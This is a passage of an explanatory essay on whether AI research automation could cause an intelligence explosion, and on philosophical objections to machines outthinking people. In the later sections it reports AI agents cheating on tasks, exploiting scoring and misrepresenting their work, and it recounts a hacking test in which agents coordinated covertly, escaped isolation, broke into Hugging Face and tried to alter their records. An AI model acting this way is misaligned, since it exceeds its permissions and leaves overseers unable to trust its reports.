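A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that research goes twice as fast each time the machines' ability doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Suppose also that the easiest discoveries come first, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75 months. The intervals add up to

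12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months

The model breaks down before then, because nothing can double infinitely often, but ability could grow a great deal first. After 43 months, ability would have doubled eight times, to 256 times its starting level, and the next doubling would take about five weeks.

The result is very different if research gets harder faster.

| Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Progress |
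|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | Speeds up |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

In every row, the machines do all the research and each generation designs a better one, as Good imagined, but this leads to an intelligence explosion only in the first row. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

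Economists summarize this balance in a single number, the returns to research effort, r. If each doubling takes d times the effort of the last, the model gives

r = ln 2 / ln d

This is 1.7 when d is 1.5, and 0.63 when d is 3. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, research speed depends only on the machines' ability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses several other things that could hold research back. The paper has more than 20 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

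One limit is computing power, because AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If a company had 100 times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth of the computing power for experiments.

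Better researchers may waste fewer experiments. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, but they may be a poor guide to what works in the biggest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether experiments must grow this way.

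The time experiments take to run also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for an experiment to run. If machines do the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project still takes just over two weeks, so it is less than five times as fast. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of this waiting by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

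A task that machines can't do would have the same effect as the two-week experiment, and it would matter more as everything else got faster. Data could also run short. A machine can test whether a change makes a training program run faster, but an AI system for biology may need slow and expensive laboratory results.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that only part of an improvement may survive the process of evaluating, training and deploying the next system. If a model finds a better way to train its successor, research speeds up only once the successor is in use.

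Money could strengthen the feedback instead, if better AI earns its makers more revenue to spend on chips and data. A simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) included such effects. Growth became infinite within six years if machines did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and full automation of software research is well beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

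### Chollet's objection

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that Good was wrong to treat intelligence as a property of a brain or a machine on its own. A child who grows up without human contact doesn't develop ordinary human abilities, despite having a human brain. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people. On this view, a machine can't make itself superintelligent on its own, because improving AI takes the work of a whole civilization.

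Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself. Scientists invent better instruments and computers, which help them do more science. But in his view progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. He added that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than a person. Samuel made a similar argument in 1964.

Chollet's point about isolation applies less to the version of the argument researchers now discuss. Chan and colleagues imagine an enormous workforce of AI systems inside a company, with access to its computers, records and staff. Language models also start with much of what civilization has written down, unlike the isolated child.

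The comparison with science is more serious, but the feedback from science to scientists has been weak. Better science gave them better tools but not better brains, and a new scientist still takes decades to raise and train. By contrast, a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, in as many copies as its chips can run.

AlphaGo Zero showed that people can build a machine that outthinks them in one task. Chollet was asking for more than that, but an intelligence explosion could begin with machines that are better than people at AI research and worse at many other things. This partly answers an objection by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who say that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Good and Chalmers both assumed something like a ladder,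 but the feedback requires only that machines keep improving at AI research, whether or not they become better at everything else.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that ideas get harder to find. One of his examples is the computer chip. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He therefore thinks anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs very strong evidence.

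This example is weaker than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 16% more researchers than the last (1.16 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 19). In the simple model, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last. The reason chip research didn't explode is that doubling the transistors on a chip didn't double the number of researchers.

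Thorstad's other main point is harder to answer. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in performance. A chess program, for example, gains a roughly constant number of Elo points each time its computing power doubles. If doubling computing efficiency produces only a slightly better AI researcher, the simple model's assumption that research speed doubles is wrong.

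One reply is that greater efficiency also lets a company run more AI researchers. If each one needs half as much computing power, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, even if none is smarter. But they would still have to avoid duplicating one another's work, and some problems are hard to divide.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster. In its model, this means that once AI systems do the research, their improvements to AI would speed up progress more than diminishing returns would slow it. The first systems to fully automate AI research might then create much better ones within months, even without more chips.

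But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. In three subfields of AI, their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, which in the simple model means that each doubling takes about 1.8 to 1.4 times the effort of the last. These estimates are uncertain enough that r could be below 1. One problem with the data is that researchers have roughly measured research effort by counting published papers on language, although language models also benefited from work in other parts of AI. The historical data also come from human researchers with growing supplies of computing power, so they can't show how a huge machine workforce would do with a fixed supply.

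### What the companies report

Companies that sell AI systems have published the most striking figures on how much AI research those systems already do. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and AI systems can write most of the code while people decide what to build.

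Anthropic's other measure, which is closer to research itself, is the share of its AI research and development (R&D) that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude models also did the rating, as the company acknowledged, so they may have overlooked weaknesses in work that resembled their own.

If the tasks in the 26% share used to take 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Machines would have to take over half the work to double the speed this way. AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, but the 26% figure doesn't include that.

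OpenAI says that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026. The company means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. The word "automated" somewhat overstates the system's independence, since OpenAI's own figures show that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene.

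Chan and colleagues report further successes and failures. One automated system took a project from the first idea through experiments to a finished paper, which passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. But they also cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The Claude agents that beat two of Anthropic's researchers at weak-to-strong training also exploited the scoring.

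Some technology executives have claimed much more than these figures justify. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk claimed in the summer of 2026 that the singularity had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody making such claims had defined the term, The Week reports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of machines improving themselves, but he compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it doesn't keep learning from its work.

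### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has an independent measure. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and finds out which ones a model can do. It then fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

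METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate is about 3.6-fold growth per year, and the second is about 17-fold.

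These numbers have become less reliable as models have improved. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable, because few of its current tasks are long enough for a model that capable to fail. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound.

A time horizon is also easy to misread. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't be counted on to complete two days of work without help. Test tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which ordinary research often lacks. The scoring in SWE-bench, a programming test, accepts many changes that the people in charge of the software would reject, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a study cited by Chan and colleagues.

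In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that is harder to score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects is a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approaches. But the result fits the companies' reports, in which machines do much of the programming and people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

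### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback itself. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. In their basic model, this happens if

a + bc > 1

A 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by a%. It also raises the models' ability by c%, and each 1% increase in ability raises the rate of improvement by b%. If the total effect, a + bc, is exactly 1, doubling the algorithms' efficiency doubles the amount they improve each year, so percentage growth stays the same. If it is above 1, percentage growth rises.

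Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would slow down without more people or chips. If models became better at research and b rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. In this model, gradual improvements in AI could therefore cross the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress.

To estimate where AI is now, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. They calculate that AI progress would keep itself accelerating if each extra point on the index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point compound to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and gains of 15% to a fourfold increase.

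By this estimate, the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger. Progress can still speed up for now because companies keep adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that leading AI companies' staff grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

The 9% depends on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a good reason to measure the work itself. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from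 AI.

Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and speeding up that process further can save at most another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that people can easily check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of network.

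They also consider that the acceleration might stay narrow. Machines might become far better than people at improving algorithms, and at much of mathematics and programming, without improving as much at work whose results are harder to check. Such machines would outthink people at AI research but not in general.

### If machines did all the research

Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think it is probably close. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

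Neither condition is safe to assume. The estimates of r have the weaknesses that Ho and Whitfill describe, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on computing power and no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an explosion far from certain. Appearing in their paper does not make the company figures more independent, since some of the team work at the companies that supplied them. Chan and colleagues want governments to require such figures and have outsiders check them.

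The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the machines would be as docile as Good required. If people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong, and a system with harmful aims could pass those aims on to the successors it helps build. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

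Riemer and Peter call the incident a "gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI and deny that it was a sign of emerging superintelligence. They are probably right about that, but it also means people can lose control of machines far less capable than the one Good described.

Marcus says people can still shut these systems off if they want to. But as Wiener warned, people may realize too late that they should, and faster research would make this more likely. If a year's progress took five weeks, two and a half years of progress at today's pace would happen during a three-month safety review.

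## Arguments that machines cannot outthink people

Every machine from Samuel's program onward has had weaknesses, so one might suspect that something inherent in machines will always keep them behind people. Lovelace's objection that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do was an early version of this idea. Later critics have looked for the obstacle in logic, the meaning of words, the human body and the concept of intelligence. Even if a critic is right about one of these, machines might still be able to outthink people.

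### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of mechanical rules can settle every question in arithmetic. His theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of deduction exact enough for a computer to check each step of a proof. Gödel coded statements and proofs as whole numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also describe proofs. He used the code to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G".

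G is the statement that the system can't prove G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which is the opposite of G, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system, one that never proves both a statement and its opposite, therefore can't prove G, which means that G is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds superior to machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It runs roughly as follows:

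1. Suppose a program can prove exactly what human mathematicians can prove. It then amounts to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So mathematicians can do something the program can't, and the supposition was false.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't remove the limit, because the enlarged system has a new sentence that it can't prove. Penrose also answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes. He argued that they can find and correct them, and that we should therefore consider only the conclusions they would accept as beyond doubt after careful checking.

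The problem is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, mathematicians must know that the system is consistent. They may have good reason to believe this about a short list of axioms, but the system in the argument has to include everything they could ever prove, and nobody has such a system to inspect.

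No one knows that people are consistent, either. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, spent years deriving arithmetic from principles he took to be basic laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that these principles led to a contradiction. Mathematicians corrected the mistake, as Penrose would expect, but finding one contradiction doesn't show that there are no others.

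It follows only that if a mathematician is a consistent machine, she can't know both which machine she is and that it is consistent. A clever computer would have the same limit on its self-knowledge.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, while everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't make them cleverer than he is. Turing made a related point in 1950. He wrote that a person might beat one machine with its Gödel sentence but could not beat all machines at once, and that some other machine might be cleverer still.

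Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it would mean that for every computer there is at least one truth that people can see and the computer cannot prove. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics despite any such limit, and a computer could still give better answers than we do about medicine, engineering or war. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. If so, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same process.

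It is also unclear how the theorem applies to actual machines. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire et al. ask whether a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any mechanical procedure, could run the "program" of a human brain. They point out that this is hard to answer because the machine is a mathematical abstraction, and we don't know what it means to build one. Language models also don't behave much like consistent systems. They guess, make mistakes and sometimes catch them, as mathematicians do. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

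### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, even though Searle still doesn't understand any Chinese.

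He concluded more generally that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. A program, he argued, only manipulates symbols according to their form, while a mind grasps what they mean, and manipulating symbols this way cannot by itself produce meaning.

Many critics have replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, rulebook included, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics think the man's head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Philosophers have argued about this for more than 40 years without agreeing.

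The dispute over Searle's Chinese room sets no limit on what a machine can do, because the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle later argued that Deep Blue did not understand chess by imagining a similar room, where a man who doesn't know chess follows rules for exchanging symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions. But the man in the room could beat the world champion, as Deep Blue did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term weak AI for the claim that machines can act intelligently. Searle attacked only what it calls strong AI, the claim that such actions can be real intelligence.

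A more practical version of the argument is that machines' lack of understanding should make their answers worse. According to the University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence’s limited ‘intelligence’* (2026), language models don't know things the way people do, because they guess the most likely next word from statistical patterns.

That is a reasonable thing to test, but it doesn't follow from how the models work. Practice with checkable rewards makes a model more likely to produce text that ends in a correct answer, so the model's most likely text may no longer be what a person would most likely have written. If understanding a subject means being able to use it on new problems, we have to test models on new problems. Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that AI "thinks" or "reasons" as people do, discusses better ways to measure machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking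 Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

If Searle is right, a machine could outthink people at everything and understand none of it. In Mint's *AI versus German philosophers*, the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski argues that machines will outdo people in many intellectual fields, if not all, yet have no consciousness or inner world. He thinks people were wrong to suppose that intelligence is what makes them special. Searle's question still matters for ethics, since only a being that can feel can suffer, but it matters much less to someone who has to compete with the machine or keep control of it.

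### Dreyfus and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, began to criticize AI research in 1965. Programs of that time mostly applied written rules to lists of facts, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work this way. A good waiter, for example, sees at a glance that a couple want to be left alone. Anyone who tries to write a rule for this soon needs more rules for when it applies, such as whether to interrupt the couple if the kitchen is about to close, and then rules for the exceptions to those.

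Dreyfus argued that people avoid this endless series because they have bodies, needs and years of life among other people. They are always in some situation, and what matters in it stands out to them. A program with no body and no situation has only its facts and no way to tell which of them are relevant. Dreyfus therefore expected AI to make little further progress.

The AI researcher Papert (1968) replied with a long and often rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. His main complaint was that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat until it finds the item, which takes about 20 checks for a list of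 a million names.

Dreyfus also judged all possible computers by those of his day, which had very little capacity. Papert asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times as much might do. He thought it was a mistake to treat whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question. Some could already play to some degree, and the useful question was how good they could get. He also warned against judging machines by how our own thinking feels to us. A person looking at a clear blue sky doesn't notice that her retina is a mosaic of separate cells, so her experience is a poor guide even to how her own brain works.

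According to Papert, Dreyfus wrote about chess programs as if nothing had happened since a child beat an unfinished program in 1960. A computer then beat Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Dreyfus also argued that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which Papert considered a routine engineering question. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI oder Mensch* that humanoid robots played ping-pong in Beijing in August 2026.

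Papert had the stronger argument about what is possible in principle, but Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of written rules. MYCIN's rules worked only for blood infections, and nobody has written rules that let a computer converse as well as a language model.

Learned networks avoid the endless series of rules because nobody has to state them. AlphaGo's network, for example, learned to predict people's moves from the positions alone. Dreyfus took networks seriously, but he and his brother Stuart argued in 1988 that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours.

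This version of his argument is the one worth testing now, and recent results count somewhat against it. On RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It did better than most systems built specially to control robots. TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Anthropic's claim that the model also improved at controlling physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. The company's video shows it unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube.

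These are the company's own results, and a video doesn't show how many attempts failed. Still, the model has no needs and did not grow up in a body. It presumably learned a good deal about bodies from writing and film made by people who have them.

If Dreyfus is right that some skills require a human life, machines will go on misjudging some human situations. This would limit machines that govern, teach or care for people. But it would not stop machines from overtaking people in mathematics or programming, and robots could still learn skills that require a body but not specifically a human one.

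### Is there a scale to be ahead on?

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Riemer and Peter argue that it makes no sense to ask whether people or AI are more intelligent, because there is no single scale on which one could surpass the other. Human intelligence comes from having a living body and learning continuously from what we do. A language model has no body or needs, and its weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it. It has trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes and drafts contracts better than nearly all of us, yet it is hopeless at some things any child can do. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* similarly calls the comparison a "category error", since human intelligence emerges from cooperation and shared meaning.

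It is true that a single score can mislead. Suppose a person and a machine get these marks out of 100:

| Task | Person | Machine now | Machine later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Programming | 60 | 95 | 95 |
| Settling a quarrel | 80 | 20 | 85 |

If the tasks count equally, today's machine averages 68 and the person 63. If settling quarrels counts for half of the total, the person wins by 68 to 56. Neither weighting is the correct one, so there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall. But the later machine beats the person at every task, and therefore under any weighting, so it has surpassed the person even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Definitions of superintelligence that require a machine to beat people at essentially all intellectual tasks describe cases like the later machine's.

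*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees. In a 2007 experiment, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, but nobody thought this put people's overall lead in doubt.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a parody of the objection, in which the writers argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. They reason that largeness might mean height, volume or weight, and people vary in all of them, so "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. But an ocean liner is larger than a person by all of these measures.

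The objection does rule out some careless inferences. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming that a system has broad abilities. It also says that silly mistakes don't, on their own, prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. How models rank also depends on the test. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London tested how well language models can find the pattern behind a sequence and predict what comes next, and that some newer models did worse than older ones.

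Even if there is no common scale for comparing people and machines, machines can still outperform people at one task after another. Riemer and Peter would presumably agree, since they say that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks.

### Learning new games

François Chollet, who also objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so that very different minds could be compared. A system's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence unless we also know how much experience and built-in knowledge it needed to acquire that skill. AlphaGo Zero played Go superbly, but only after millions of training games. A person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, so AlphaGo Zero was a slow learner by Chollet's definition.

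Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have built a test of this kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a collection of small, abstract games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out how it behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. The test also compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with the median among people who completed it, so a system can't do well just by trying everything.

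AI systems scored poorly at first, with a best score of 0.5% in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and on 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores:

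| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting without it. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol got that score in the standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had made this mistake.

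OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness made its models look worse than they were. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol could solve all six levels of one game when it kept its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he doesn't mind as long as the companies report the settings and the cost.

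The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they all played under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems at least as fair for comparing Astra with people, because a person doesn't forget her train of thought after every move and start again from her notes.

In that setup, with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. A model's weights don't change while it runs, as Riemer and Peter say, but it can evidently still learn a new game within a session by keeping track of what it finds out.

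There are good reasons not to make too much of this. The baseline is a typical member of the public, not a gifted one. Measuring efficiency in moves also leaves out the model's training before the test. A person who had practised on a thousand similar games would need fewer moves too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives targeted training as a plausible reason for Opus 5's big improvement. If Astra had such training, its score partly measures skill in this type of game, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

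People are also much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people to attempt about 1,470 games, far more than the test contains. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### Very good and very bad at once

Astra is also a good example of how uneven these systems are. It solved two of Erdős's open problems and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but it scored only 29.8% on the simulated robot test. In the standard harness, without its full memory, it scored 62.7% on the games, which means it did badly on many that ordinary people can solve. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Astra scored 41.4%, while the best of the recent models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%, Hindustan Times reports.

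Fable 5.2 also has strange gaps. Anthropic says the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, yet it scored 51.4% on AutomationBench. According to TheZvi, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

Some of the gaps close quickly. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high on the robot test as the previous version, which scored 27.6%. We would expect such gains if models are weak at what they haven't practised, since developers can add practice wherever they notice a failure. But failures nobody has noticed may remain, as KataGo's did for years. Moravec's paradox suggests that these may be in things people do without effort and would not think to test.

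Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing humanity's last exam*, dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction and a distraction from making AI useful. The uneven ability of today's AI is evidence against the claim that it outthinks people in general, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. As taz points out, AI can do harm while it is still less clever than people, so it doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it passes them.

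GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Astra model, which is far better at the games, never did so in that test.

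## What AI researchers expect and why they disagree

Few AI researchers think arguments like these rule out a machine as capable as people. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person, including work outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9% said nobody could ever build one. Researchers disagree far more about when AGI will arrive, which methods it will require and how dangerous it would be.

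### When they expect it

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer in 2016 was 2061. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their median answer was 2047. In December 2024 the median was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

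*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median estimate was around 2040 to 2050. That estimate was for a lower standard, machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

The newest large survey gives later dates than AI Impacts' last one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it comes by then, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at predicting events, said 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, so their date for an even chance would be after 2050.

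| Answered in | What machines must be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
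| December 2024 | Every occupation, fully automated | 2098 |
| April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

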